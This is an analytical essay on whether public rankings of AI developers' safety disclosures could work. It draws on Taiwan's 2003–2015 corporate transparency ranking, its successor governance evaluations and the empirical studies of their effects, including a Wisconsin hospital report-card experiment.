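# Public Rankings of AI Developers' Safety Disclosure and the Precedent of Taiwan's Transparency Ranking

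## How Taiwan ranked its listed companies on disclosure

The Information Disclosure and Transparency Ranking System (IDTRS) was a yearly evaluation of how much Taiwan's listed companies told their investors. It ran from 2003 to 2015 and covered nearly every company on the island's two stock markets. Its organisers scored each company's disclosures and published grades, but they imposed no fines and left any consequences to the market. The system is an obvious model for people who want AI companies to reveal more about the risks of their products. In both cases, the company knows far more than the outsiders who carry the risk, and the law requires it to disclose only part of what they want to know. A third party can still read what each company has published and count the disclosures, even without access to the company or the power to punish it. Taiwan did this for twelve rounds and was covering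 more than 1,300 companies by the end, while the rankings of AI companies are only a few years old.

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They publish much of their safety information in two kinds of document. A system card (some developers call it a model card) accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which precautions the developer will take if a model turns out to have particular dangerous capabilities. Developers differ widely in how much they commit to disclose in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve developers. Three commit to disclosing their risk assessments on a continuing basis, while most only list the kinds of risk they look at. In its framework, OpenAI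 commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each category of capability it tracks and its reasoning for deciding to deploy a model. Google DeepMind names the capabilities it tracks but does not commit to publishing system cards.

Academics already score AI developers on their openness. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a Stanford-led project, scored ten developers on 100 indicators using only public information. Its precedents were social science indexes, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and a ranking of companies by the group Ranking Digital Rights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported its case for transparency with the index's 2024 edition, in which 14 developers averaged 32% on disclosing where their data came from. The hope behind such scores is that disclosure changes conduct. According to *What Should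 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models used inside the companies that develop them, disclosure can encourage developers to adopt responsible practices and stick to them, and it lets outsiders spot lapses. Taiwan's main exchange made much the same prediction about listed companies in 2003.

### Why the exchange set it up

Listed shares in Taiwan trade either on the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) or on a smaller over-the-counter market, the Taipei Exchange (TPEx), formerly the GreTai Securities Market. In 1998 a series of frauds came to light in which insiders had stripped assets from their own companies. These frauds, and later Enron's collapse in the United States in 2001, put pressure on the authorities to reform corporate governance. *Effects of the Information Disclosure and Evaluation System on Earnings Management* (Chang and Fang, 2006)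 describes further scandals at listed companies in the years around the ranking's launch, some of which led to penalties for accountants at well-known firms.

They also explain why companies had disclosed so little. The great majority of Taiwan's shareholders were small private investors who asked for little information and had no training in analysing it, so companies felt little pressure to provide any. In a Standard & Poor's survey of the Asia-Pacific region, Singapore led with an average of 7 points, while Taiwan got 5 for financial information and 2 for everything else.

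The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) reviewed the disclosure ratings offered by international financial firms and judged that they did not fit Taiwanese practice. It instead commissioned a local non-profit foundation, the Securities and Futures Institute (SFI). *九十二年工作目標*, the TWSE's list of goals for 2003, scheduled the design for completion by the middle of that year and the launch for the second half. *九十二年業務推動要項*, its review of the year's work, gives the purpose as raising the quality of disclosure and encouraging companies to disclose voluntarily. Before the ranking began, the SFI held briefings for companies in the north, centre and south of the island.

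### How a round worked

The fullest account of the procedure is Taiwan Stock Exchange's *資訊揭露評鑑問答集* (2014), a question-and-answer guide for companies in the twelfth and last round. According to the guide, every listed company had to undergo the evaluation unless an exclusion applied, including foreign companies with their primary listing in Taiwan. Chang and Fang report that the early rounds' exclusions included companies whose shares had stopped trading or been delisted, whose head faced prosecution over a matter of integrity, or whose auditors doubted that the business could continue.

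SFI staff used only public material, namely companies' own websites and their filings on the Market Observation Post System, the official website for company filings. They did not visit anyone or conduct interviews. They also did not check whether disclosures were true, so a high score showed only that a company had published the information. The exchange said that the material was open to public scrutiny and that a company publishing falsehoods would be legally liable.

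Taiwan Stock Exchange's *About Information Disclosure and Transparency Ranking System* lists five areas that the questions, or indicators, covered: compliance, timeliness, financial forecasts, the annual report and the company website. Chen (2006), in *Study the effect of revised the Information Transparency and Disclosure Rankings System*, counts 81 indicators in an early version, and by the eleventh round there were 109. The largest group covered the contents of the annual report. In the twelfth round, items 88 to 109 concerned the website, and a company without one scored zero on all 22.

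Each indicator was a yes-or-no question worth one point. Mandatory items asked for something the law already required, voluntary items asked for more, and both counted the same. Items that did not apply to a company dropped out of its total, so the score was a simple ratio:

score = items marked "yes" ÷ items that apply to the company

A company to which 105 of 109 items applied, and which earned 84 of them, would score 80%.

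To earn a "yes", a company had to disclose what it had actually done that year. The SFI gave no point for statements of general principle or intention. On dividend policy, it wanted the conditions and the amounts, such as a payout of 50% of distributable earnings with 80% of it in cash. One voluntary item covered financial reports in English on the website, and a company that translated its four main statements but left out the notes earned no point. A company that had paid its auditor no fees for other work had to write "0" or "none", because a blank did not count. If an indicator concerned the annual report, the same facts in a prospectus or on the filing website earned no point. The exchange explained that scores had to be comparable, that some investors could not go online and that the annual report was still their main source.

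Some companies objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from naming major customers. The exchange replied that investors needed the information to see how much a business depended on a few buyers, and that companies should be able to use a code in place of a customer's name if the regulator agreed.

Before the grades came out, each company could check its provisional result on every item. If it disagreed, it could request a review by a deadline and give its reasons, and the SFI would mark the disputed items again and report back. Chang and Fang report SFI figures showing that, in the first two rounds, 97% and then 99% of companies checked their results online, and 28% and then 27% disputed them in writing. They take this as a sign of how seriously companies took the evaluation. The dispute rate is weaker evidence of this than the share that checked, because unclear indicators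 would also produce many objections. Still, almost every company checked its marks even though the exchange published least about them in those two rounds.

The scheme had rewards and no penalties. From the third round, the organisers gave awards to companies with outstanding scores, and from the fifth they added a prize for improvement. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange guide, the main consequence for a company was the market's reaction, with greater transparency expected to raise its value and lower its cost of capital. Researchers have since tested this claim.

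### What the public saw

Investors saw companies' grades but never the item-by-item marks behind them. In the first two rounds, the exchange named only the companies in the top third. From the third round, it listed every company in one of five tiers: A+, A, B, C and C-. As companies improved and crowded into the upper tiers, it moved to seven: A++, A+, A, A-, B, C and C-. It had made this change by the tenth round, when 29 companies received an A++.

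Even under the first rule, anyone who knew that a company had taken part and could not find it on the list could tell that the SFI had classed it as "less transparent" rather than "more transparent". The third round also distinguished companies that had just missed the top third from those at the very bottom.

The dates of these rounds cause trouble, because sources count them in three different ways. The twelfth round shows how. It scored filings made during 2014, together with the annual report for 2013 (which companies issued for their shareholders' meetings in 2014), and the results came out in 2015. When the Taiwan Stock Exchange history of the scheme puts the top-third rule in "2002 and 2003" and the full listing from 2004, it appears to be using the years of the annual reports. *The Market Effect of Information Disclosure and Transparency Ranking in Taiwan* (2017) has the scheme running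 from 2003 to 2014, which are the years of the filings. An end date of 2015 refers to publication. Counting back from the twelfth round gives the following:

| Round | Annual report | Other filings | Results published | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | Names of the top third |
| 2 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | Names of the top third |
| 3 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | Every company, in five tiers |
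| 11 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Every company, in seven tiers |
| 12 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Every company, in seven tiers |

Companies were first scored on their conduct in 2003, but the lowest-ranked companies' grades did not become public until 2006. A study that compares the years before and after 2003 therefore measures the effect of introducing the whole scheme. Only a comparison around the third round comes close to isolating the effect of publishing every company's grade.

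### The eleventh round in figures

The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) announced the results of the eleventh round on 26 June 2014 in *To enhance corporate transparency, the 11th Information Disclosure and Transparency Ranking results*. The SFI had scored 1,350 companies, 773 from the TWSE and 577 from the over-the-counter market, on 109 indicators, of which 65 were mandatory and 44 voluntary.

The SFI scored companies in the IDTRS whether or not they wanted to be ranked. Accounts of the ranking often mention voluntary disclosure, but companies had a choice only over the 44 items that went beyond the law. If all 109 items applied to a company and it satisfied only the mandatory ones, it would score 65 out of 109, or just under 60%. To score higher, it had to disclose information that no rule required. The exchange told companies that obeying the regulations would not necessarily earn a good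 grade.

The average score on the mandatory items was 87.32%, and the exchange concluded that most companies were complying with the rules. That is a generous reading, because the average company missed about eight items if all 65 applied. Some of those misses may not have been breaches, however, since the SFI could refuse a point for an answer it found too vague. The announcement gave no average for the voluntary items, which would have shown how far companies had gone beyond their legal duties. Chang and Fang cite an early survey in which most companies met the basic requirements, and high and low scorers differed mainly on the voluntary items.

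49 companies earned an A++, up from 29 the year before, and 61 earned an A+, up from 46. Together they made up about 8% of the companies in the round. The exchange attributed the increase to the companies' own efforts. But its committee set the boundaries between tiers based on each round's results, so the number of A++ companies depended partly on the committee's choice. Companies also had years of practice by then, and the SFI published sample answers for them to copy. The increase in top grades could therefore reflect better information for investors or more skill at filling in the form.

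### The successor

In December 2013 Taiwan's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, issued a five-year plan for corporate governance that included a broader evaluation among its main projects. The Securities and Futures Institute (SFI) also ran this evaluation. Its report on the first Corporate Governance Evaluation, *第一屆公司治理評鑑系統評鑑結果暨評鑑程序說明* (2015), came out on 30 April and covered 798 TWSE companies and 595 from the over-the-counter market. The new evaluation had taken over most of the IDTRS's key indicators, and the exchange closed the IDTRS after its twelfth set of results that year.

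Disclosure became one of several subjects evaluated. In the Securities and Futures Institute (SFI)'s *2023 Corporate Governance Evaluation Results in Taiwan* (2024), "increasing information transparency" accounts for 15 of the 80 indicators and 19% of the score. The other indicators cover shareholders' rights, the board and sustainable development. Besides public documents, the SFI now uses regulators' records and questionnaires that companies' internal and external auditors fill in. Poor performers can now also face supervisory measures where appropriate, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *ESG Evaluation System Overview*.

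The exchange still publishes a result for every company, now in seven bands by rank: the top 5%, then 6–20%, 21–35%, 36–50%, 51–65%, 66–80% and 81–100%. The 2023 list names the 190 TWSE companies in the lowest band as well as the 48 in the highest. The exchange also ranks companies within five groups by industry and market value, so that a small manufacturer is not compared only with the largest banks and chipmakers. Under the old IDTRS letter grades, the number of A++ companies could rise by 69% in a year. Each band now holds a fixed share of companies, so the top band cannot fill up in the same way, and a company that improves only as fast as its rivals stays where it is. As a result, the bands cannot be used to tell whether the market as a whole is disclosing more.

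The evaluation was still running in 2026. Its eleventh round covered 1,749 companies, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *The 11th Round (2024) Corporate Governance Evaluation Results Are Announced* (2025). Its twelfth covered 1,810, according to *Corporate Governance*, a page where the electronics company TXC lists its own results by year. Anita Lo of the exchange had said to expect the twelfth-round results by the end of April 2026. In May, the cable and connector maker BizLink (2026) announced that it had placed in the top 5% for the second year in a row. It had been in the 6–20% band in the 2023 list.

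The scheme became the ESG (environmental, social and governance) Evaluation starting with the 2026 evaluation year. In its first round, governance carries 48% of the weight, social matters 31% and the environment 21%, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's sustainability report, *永續報告書*. Participation remains compulsory for listed companies, as the news site Reccessary reports, and a committee of 14, including nine academics and industry experts, oversees the process. The exchange announces each year's results by the end of the following April, so the first ESG grades are due in spring 2027.

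## Whether publication changed what Taiwanese companies did

Researchers have studied the IDTRS since its earliest rounds, and several conclude that it worked. They have examined whether companies disclosed more, whether investors used the grades, and whether companies behaved better, for example by reporting their profits more honestly. Later papers sometimes cite evidence on one of these questions as if it answered another, but a ranking could achieve any of these results without the others. Companies might publish more information that nobody reads, or investors might reward high grades that companies had earned by learning to fill in the form.

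Most of the studies compare companies before and after 2003, so their estimates of the ranking's effect include the effects of everything else that changed in those years. The usual remedy is a control group of similar companies that were not ranked over the same period. If disclosure rose by eight points at ranked companies and by five at unranked ones, the best estimate of the ranking's effect is three points.

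A control group is hard to find in Taiwan because the SFI began scoring nearly every listed company at once. The few it left out were mostly in legal or financial trouble. Other reforms came at around the same time. Chang and Fang mention that the regulator was setting up the official filing website and revising the disclosure rules, and that transparency was one of the five principles in a governance code for listed companies.

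Even a perfect control group would show only the combined effect of scoring companies, telling them their results and publishing their grades. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers need a case where publication changed while the scoring and private feedback stayed the same. This nearly happened in the third round, when the exchange began to grade every company.

### Whether companies disclosed more

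The companies' grades are the most direct evidence. *The Influence of Information Disclosure Transparency and Transparency Rankings on Earnings Informativeness* (Shiue, Tseng and Chiou, 2018) counts the companies in each tier from 2005 to 2010. The share with an A+ or an A rose from 19% (195 of 1,032) to 39% (459 of 1,190), and the share with a C or C- fell from 25% to 14%.

Disclosure appears to have increased, but the tiers are a poor measure of how much. The SFI used 62 indicators in the first round and 114 in the eighth, and its committee reset the boundaries between tiers each round. In Shiue and colleagues' sample, 122 companies moved up at least one tier in 2007 and 202 moved down. In 2008, 320 moved up and 36 moved down. Companies are unlikely to have changed their habits so sharply in a year, so part of the swing probably came from the scoring.

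The tiers also provide no baseline from before the ranking, since the SFI scored nothing older than the annual reports for 2002. A researcher could create one by checking older annual reports against a fixed list of items. Shiue and colleagues cite a 2008 study that scored Taiwanese annual reports with its own index to estimate companies' cost of capital. Applying the same method to reports from 2000 to 2006 would show fairly directly whether companies disclosed more, but none of the studies below did this.

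### A valuation gap in place of disclosure

In *Information disclosure, transparency ranking system and firms' value deviation*, Chu, Ho and colleagues (2018) conclude that the ranking was "remarkably effective" in getting companies to improve their disclosure. They measured "value deviation", the gap between a company's market value and the value its accounts would suggest, not disclosure itself. They reason that investors who know more about a company will price it more accurately, so a smaller gap indicates better disclosure. But the gap can shrink for many other reasons.

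Their sample consists of 702 companies with complete accounts for every year from 2001 to 2004, which gives 2,808 yearly observations. They ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The factor of interest was a marker set to 1 in 2003 and 2004 and to 0 in 2001 and 2002. Its coefficient was -0.10, with a t-value of -4.65. (A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually called significant.) Chu and colleagues read this as a 10% reduction in the gap, which they attribute to the ranking.

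The marker identifies only the years 2003 and 2004. It had the same value for every company in a given year, so it cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of anything else that affected the whole market in those years. The large t-value does not solve this problem, because it reflects how many companies there were and how much they varied. Another thousand ranked companies would have raised it without adding any unranked companies for comparison. The study in effect has only four observations, one per year, with which to explain what made 2003 and 2004 different.

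Chu and colleagues also estimated each year separately, with 2001 as the baseline, for their main measure and three alternatives. For the alternatives, they calculated a company's expected value from its industry's sales, assets or operating earnings. The last column below is a projection that assumes the change from 2001 to 2002 continued at the same pace.

| Measure of the gap | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | Average of 2003 and 2004 | Average if the 2001–02 fall had continued |
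|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | -0.08 | -0.07 | -0.21 | -0.14 | -0.20 |
| Based on sales | -0.12 | -0.20 | -0.38 | -0.29 | -0.30 |
| Based on assets | -0.15 | -0.12 | -0.29 | -0.21 | -0.38 |
| Based on operating earnings | -0.18 | -0.33 | -0.49 | -0.41 | -0.45 |

On the main measure, the gap fell by 0.08 in 2002, before the SFI had scored any companies. It hardly changed in 2003, the first year of scoring, and then fell again in 2004. The headline figure of -0.10 is the average for the last two years (-0.14) minus the average for the first two (-0.04).

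Chu and colleagues attribute the early fall to companies preparing for the ranking to avoid a bad first grade. That is possible, but the exchange had planned to finish designing the system only in mid-2003, so companies could not have known in 2002 which items would count. A market-wide change that began before the ranking would produce the same numbers without requiring any foresight. On all four measures, the average fall in 2003 and 2004 was no larger than the projection. One year is weak evidence of a trend, and a defender of the ranking could point to 2004, when the first results came out and the main measure fell by 0.14. But every company went through that year together, so a market-wide change could also explain that fall. Allowing for early preparation also makes the theory hard to refute, because falls both before and after 2003 then count as effects of the ranking.

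If companies were preparing for the ranking, those with the worst disclosure should have changed the most. Chu and colleagues tested something close to this by repeating the regression on companies that the first ranking had classed as more transparent. They expected a weaker response, since these companies had less room to improve, and they cite the t-value of -3.35, compared with -4.65 for the full sample, as evidence of one. But the coefficient was larger in magnitude, at -0.13 compared with -0.10. The t-value was smaller in magnitude because the sample fell from 2,808 firm-years to 888, which should raise the standard error by a factor of about 1.8, almost exactly the increase that occurred. On two of the other measures, the transparent companies' coefficient was also larger than the full sample's, and on the last it was about the same. The results therefore don't support the claim that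 less transparent companies responded more. The grouping is also flawed because it uses grades from after the scheme began, so a company could have entered the transparent group by improving in response to the ranking.

It is also unclear what the main measure captures. The text describes it as a residual, the part of a company's market value left over after a regression predicts it from book equity, profit and debt. In an ordinary regression, residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with the predictors. Here the measure averages 0.94 and rises steeply with book equity, with a coefficient of 0.71 and a t-value of 57. The same predictors, with some further controls, account for 83% of its variation. Running a separate regression for each industry could cause some departure from the usual pattern, but hardly one this large. An appendix defines the measure differently, as market equity plus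 debt relative to total assets, but there is no obvious reason for that ratio to rise so steeply with size. The numbers would make more sense if the measure mostly reflected a company's size relative to others in its industry. In that case, the fall in the measure would not be evidence of more accurate pricing.

The measure is also negative for companies that the market valued below the benchmark, and for those companies a lower number means a wider gap. The median of the asset-based version is only 0.08, so probably close to half of the observations are negative. To show that pricing became more accurate, Chu and colleagues would have needed to use the gap's absolute size. Taken at face value, their coefficient means that market values fell by about 10% relative to the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the exchange's prediction that transparency would raise companies' value.

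The other checks do not solve these problems. Removing extreme values changes the main coefficient to -0.08. Restricting the sample to electronics companies makes it more negative, at -0.28, which the authors take to mean that the ranking was especially effective in that industry. But a change in how investors valued technology shares would have produced the same result.

Chu and colleagues also cite earlier work as evidence that the ranking encouraged voluntary disclosure, including *Voluntary disclosure, excess executive compensation, and firm value* (Chung, Judge and Li, 2015). That paper's main results are that excessive executive pay goes with lower company value in general, but with higher value at companies that voluntarily disclose a lot. These results compare companies with different disclosure habits and don't show whether the ranking changed those habits.

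### Whether investors used the grades

Professional analysts were among the people most likely to notice better disclosure. Chang, Chang and Fang (2013), in *The effects of information transparency on analysts' forecasts*, find that earnings forecasts became more accurate after the IDTRS began and that analysts disagreed less with one another. After the launch, analysts also made smaller errors about companies in the "more transparent" group. The improvement over time may have occurred simply because profits became easier to predict, and the difference between groups may exist because companies with good grades were easier to forecast anyway. Shiue and colleagues found that size was by far the strongest factor in a company's tier, and that profitable companies, companies with less debt and clients of the largest audit firms also tended to get better grades.

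In their own study, they tested whether the share prices of better-graded companies followed profits more closely. Across 5,550 firm-years from 2005 to 2010, they found no significant difference between tiers (coefficient = 0.025, t = 0.38). They then tried to correct for the non-random assignment of tiers by replacing each company's actual tier with the one predicted from its size, profits and other characteristics. The link then appeared, but only at the 10% significance level (t = 1.80), which is weak support. The predicted tiers also correlated more strongly with company size (0.59) than with the actual tiers (0.39), so the result may largely describe how investors treat big companies.

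Shiue and colleagues got a stronger result when they looked at changes in tier. In 1,580 such cases, share returns followed profits more closely after an upgrade than after a downgrade (t = 3.03). Company size does not explain this, because upgrades were about as common at small companies as at large ones. However, more than a third of the upgrades came in 2008, when the financial crisis may have altered the usual link between profits and share prices. Upgraded companies did not perform better the following year than downgraded ones.

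*Effect of information disclosure and transparency ranking system on mispricing of accruals* (Lee and Lee, 2015) examines a common mistake by investors, which is to treat accruals as equal to cash. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, so investors who make this mistake can pay too much for a share. Lee and Lee first found slightly less overpricing at highly ranked companies, with a clearer reduction where more of the shareholders were sophisticated institutions. After they controlled for other influences on share returns, accruals no longer predicted abnormal returns, which left no clear mispricing for the ranking to correct. Chu and colleagues cite the study as showing that the ranking helped to reduce mispricing, but they don't mention the result with these controls.

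All of these studies also have trouble separating the effect of a company's grade from the effect of its disclosure, because an investor could read a fuller annual report and value the company more accurately without looking at the grade. Researchers can test whether the grade itself matters with an event study, which measures how share prices move in the days around an announcement, after subtracting the overall market's movement.

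The thesis *Information Transparency Ranking, Credit Rating and Stock Prices* applies this method to the five tiers and finds the opposite of what its author expected. Shares in companies with an A or a B fell, and those in companies with a C or C- rose. The price movements may have been reactions to profits rather than to the grades, which, as the thesis points out, came out close to the companies' annual and first-quarter reports. All the grades also came out on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many companies' shares together.

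Studies disagree on whether changes in tier are related to share prices. *A study on Changes of Information Transparency and Disclosure Ranking*, a thesis on the third to fifth rounds, finds no significant relation between share prices and either upgrades or downgrades, although profits explained share prices better at highly graded companies. *The Momentum Phenomena of Good News, Bad News and Returns in Taiwan*, by 胥, 李 and 賴, uses the results published from 2006 to 2012 and finds that an investor who bought shares in upgraded companies and sold shares in downgraded ones would have made money over periods of one to twelve months. If the grades caused these gains, investors reacted to them slowly, because a prompt reaction would have left little to gain in later months. But companies that improve their disclosure may also be improving in other ways, which investors could have learned about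 from other sources.

The evidence on the successor scheme, the Corporate Governance Evaluation, is no clearer. Lin and Hsiao's *The Influence of Corporate Governance Evaluation on Stock Prices* examined companies ranked in the top 5% and found no significant abnormal returns around the announcements in 2018 and 2019. In 2020, returns were positive before the announcement and negative after it. Lin and Hsiao infer that investors had begun to value a high ranking, but this inference rests on a single year, and share prices were unusually volatile in the early months of the pandemic.

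### Whether companies managed their earnings less

Most research on conduct concerns earnings management, in which executives use the freedom that accounting rules give them to make profits look better or smoother. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually estimate what a company's accruals should be from its sales and other figures. They treat the difference between the actual and estimated accruals, called discretionary accruals, as a sign of manipulation.

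Chang and Fang did this for 281 companies with complete data from 1989 to 2004. For each company, they estimated the normal relationship over the 1990s and used it to predict accruals from 2000 onwards. Discretionary accruals fell significantly between 2002 and 2003, after controls for company size, debt, cash flow and other factors, and stayed near the new level in 2004.

This result depends heavily on the choice of 2002 as the starting point. On the paper's standardised scale, the average was -0.088 in 2001, 0.162 in 2002, 0.027 in 2003 and 0.040 in 2004. The fall in 2003 therefore reversed about half of the previous year's sharp rise, and the average stayed above its 2001 level in both 2003 and 2004. When the yearly averages were compared without controls, only the rise in 2002 was significant. An unusually bad 2002 followed by a partial return to normal would produce much the same pattern.

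Chang and Fang then added a control group, which Chu and colleagues did not have. They compared 811 ranked companies with 193 unranked ones, which were either on Taiwan's emerging-stock board or public without a full listing. Few of the unranked companies had long enough records for the first method, so Chang and Fang used a simpler estimate of discretionary accruals that needed data only from 1999.

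| Change in discretionary accruals | 811 ranked companies | 193 unranked companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2002 | +0.001 | -0.025 |
| 2002 to 2003 | -0.012 (significant) | +0.027 |
| 2003 to 2004 | -0.003 | +0.001 |
| 2002 to 2004 | -0.015 (significant) | +0.029 |

The best evidence that the scheme as a whole affected conduct is that ranked companies improved in 2003 and unranked ones did not. Chang and Fang tested each group separately but did not report a test of the difference between them, the relevant comparison. From their coefficients and t-values, the difference for 2002 to 2003 is about -0.039, with a t-value of roughly -2, right at the usual threshold for significance.

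Most of that difference comes from a rise among the unranked companies, which only reversed their fall the year before. Measured from 2001, the difference in 2003 is about -0.013, a third as large. The unranked companies were also less established and traded under different rules, so they may have responded differently to the economy. Comparing the two groups also cannot separate the ranking's effect from that of other reforms that applied only to listed companies, such as the governance code.

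The timing suggests that publishing the grades had little effect in itself. The SFI was already scoring companies in 2003 but published no results until 2004. An improvement in the 2003 accounts could therefore have come from companies expecting publication, from their knowing about the scoring or from something else, but not from a published grade. Discretionary accruals then stayed about the same in 2004, when the first grades appeared.

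Chang and Fang also found that earnings management fell more at companies whose executives and directors owned a larger share. They had predicted this because they believed these companies had managed their earnings more beforehand. But companies in the "more transparent" group did not manage their earnings significantly less than those in the "less transparent" group. Chang and Fang suggest that two categories were too coarse to tell companies apart. Another possible explanation is that disclosure scores had little to do with honest accounting, since the SFI did not check whether what companies published was true.

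### When the exchange began to grade everyone

Two studies used the third round's move to five tiers. The more direct is Cheng Hsin-ting's (鄭欣婷, 2007) master's thesis at National Chengchi University, *資訊揭露評鑑系統對企業盈餘管理行為之影響 – 以第三屆分級結果探討*. Cheng found that grading every company reduced earnings management by more than naming only the transparent ones had in the first two rounds. Companies graded A+ or A also managed their earnings less than those graded B or C, although there was no difference between B and C. This fits Chang and Fang's suggestion that two categories had been too few.

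Hsu, Liu and Li (2015), in *The Effects of the Information Disclosure and Transparency Rankings System on Earnings*, also compared the periods before and after the 2005 revision. They examined both accruals and "real activities manipulation", in which managers change how they run the business to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. They report that the ranking system reduced both kinds of manipulation, and that companies with better grades manipulated less under both the old and new ways of publishing results. This makes it less likely that companies swapped one form of manipulation for the other.

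The third round is a better test of the effect of publicity than the launch. By then the SFI had scored companies and shown them their marks for two rounds, so companies learned little about themselves from the new tiers, while the public learned much more, especially about companies outside the top third.

In the same round, however, the organisers also began giving awards to the highest scorers and added a separate list of companies that were especially transparent on voluntary items. Cheng also found less earnings management among the companies on this list. If executives responded to the third round, they may have been pursuing praise as much as avoiding embarrassment. The embarrassment was mild in any case, since Shiue and colleagues count no C- grades for 2005, and more than half of the companies received a B.

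The new tiers also applied to every ranked company at once, so there was again no control group. Researchers could get around this by comparing companies that had just made the top third in the second round with companies that had just missed it. The public already knew that the first group had done well, while the second group went from having no published grade to having one. If publication changed what companies did, the second group should have changed more.

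Cheng found that earnings management fell more at large companies than at small ones. This faintly suggests that publicity did have an effect, because large companies attract more attention from the press and investors. But large companies also tended to score well, so many were probably on the published list already and had less to fear from the new one.

Taiwan's record therefore moderately supports the claim that companies managed their earnings less under the scheme as a whole, and weakly supports the claim that publishing every company's grade caused the reduction. The weak support comes mainly from Cheng and from Hsu and colleagues, whose before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the fuller list from the effects of the awards, the extra list or other events in those years. These studies provide no direct evidence on whether companies disclosed more because the public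 could see their grades.

The Corporate Governance Evaluation, which succeeded the transparency ranking, repeated part of the pattern. 薛, 邱 and 邱, in *Corporate Governance Ranking Mechanisms and Earnings Quality*, found that discretionary accruals fell after the evaluation began, but that better-ranked companies did not have more reliable earnings. They suggest that most companies had improved, leaving little difference between them for the ranking to detect. Wider publicity probably did not start the decline in accruals. The exchange had been publishing every company's disclosure grade since 2006 and, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange, it published only the top 20% in the new evaluation's first round.

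## Tests that compare published scores with unpublished ones

Researchers in Taiwan could not compare companies whose grades were published with similar companies whose grades stayed private. Studies elsewhere of hospitals, polluters, restaurants and exporters have come closer to making that comparison.

In a clean test, someone would score every organisation on the same criteria and let chance sort them into three groups. The scorer would publish the results of one group, send the second group its results in private and tell the third group nothing. Two subtractions would then separate the effects:

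effect of private feedback = change in the private group − change in the untold group

publicity effect = change in the published group − change in the private group

Organisations in the private group must not expect their scores to be published later, or they will start acting as if the scores were already public. The researchers also need to measure the change with something other than the score, which can rise with practice alone.

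### Hospitals in Wisconsin

The closest case began in the autumn of 2001 around Madison, Wisconsin. The Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care for their staff, published *QualityCounts*, a safety report on 24 hospitals. It showed whether each hospital had fewer deaths and complications than expected, about as many, or more, in surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, cardiac care and maternity care. The best hospitals were at the top of the page and the worst at the bottom. The report went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers mailed it to their workers' homes.

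Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around the public report. They randomly assigned the 98 general hospitals in Wisconsin that it did not cover to receive either a confidential report on their own results or no report. They give a total of 115 hospitals after dropping seven with inadequate data, but the groups in their table (24 with a public report, 41 with a private report and 46 with no report) add up to 111. About nine months after the public report's release, they surveyed chief executives, medical directors and heads of quality improvement. *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005) added two years of data on patients.

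| Outcome | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 7 of 8 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 11 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that still scored worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

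The largest difference was in haemorrhage, which hospitals saw as a major cause of their low obstetric scores. Hospitals with a private report knew as much about their own results as those whose scores appeared in the newspaper, but far fewer of them did anything about haemorrhage.

The patient data support the same conclusion. Some low scorers would have improved anyway because they had just had a bad year, but that should have helped all three groups. An exact test on the public and private counts in the last row gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

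The result is weaker when all the hospitals are included. After adjusting for hospital size and for how much scores varied, Hibbard and colleagues found that hospitals with either kind of report had improved more than those with none, but they found no significant difference between public and private reports (t = 0.13). The difference became significant (t = 2.36) when they left out one large regional hospital, the only one on the public list whose rating had fallen. The average improvements were then 0.69 with a public report, 0.37 with a private one and 0.10 with none. On those figures, private feedback added 0.27 and publication a further 0.32. However, they removed the hospital after seeing its result, which excluded relevant evidence about the effect of publication.

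The way hospitals were assigned to groups is a bigger weakness. Hospitals were randomly assigned to get a private report or no report, but the 24 in the public group were included because the Alliance operated in their area. Anything else that happened in south central Wisconsin could have affected them all, and the Alliance had already been pressing them to improve. Hibbard and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups at the start, but groups this small could differ substantially without a test detecting it. Only 5% of the public group had scored better than expected in maternity care, compared with 21% and 26% of the other two groups. The public group also learned more about how its peers had done than the private group did, so publication was not the only difference between them.

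The survey also has problems. Hospitals reported their own activities, there was no survey before the release, and the response rate was 75% in the public group, compared with 52% in the group with no report. The patient data do not depend on anyone's answers, which is a good reason to give them more weight.

Hospitals seem to have acted to protect their reputations. Hospitals on the public list expected the report to affect their public image but not their share of patients. They were right about the patients, as Hibbard and colleagues found no movement towards better-rated hospitals across 2,234 hospital stays. But people did remember the results. Before the release, 40% of those surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Among people who had come across the report, 63% could do so soon after the release and 46% two years later. Only 10% of people who knew of the report had used it to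 choose or recommend a hospital in those two years, but almost half had talked about it. Changing hospital usually meant changing doctor, because local doctors were tied to particular hospitals. Patients might have moved in a freer market.

Publication also made the hospitals angry. On a five-point scale, staff at hospitals with published scores rated the validity of the data at 2.1, compared with 2.6 at those with unpublished scores, and the worst performers in obstetrics were the most dismissive. They still worked on their obstetrics, so complaints about a ranking's methods don't prove that it has failed. But when Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities with similar report cards, they found that disputes over goals, methods and publication had weakened some of the report cards.

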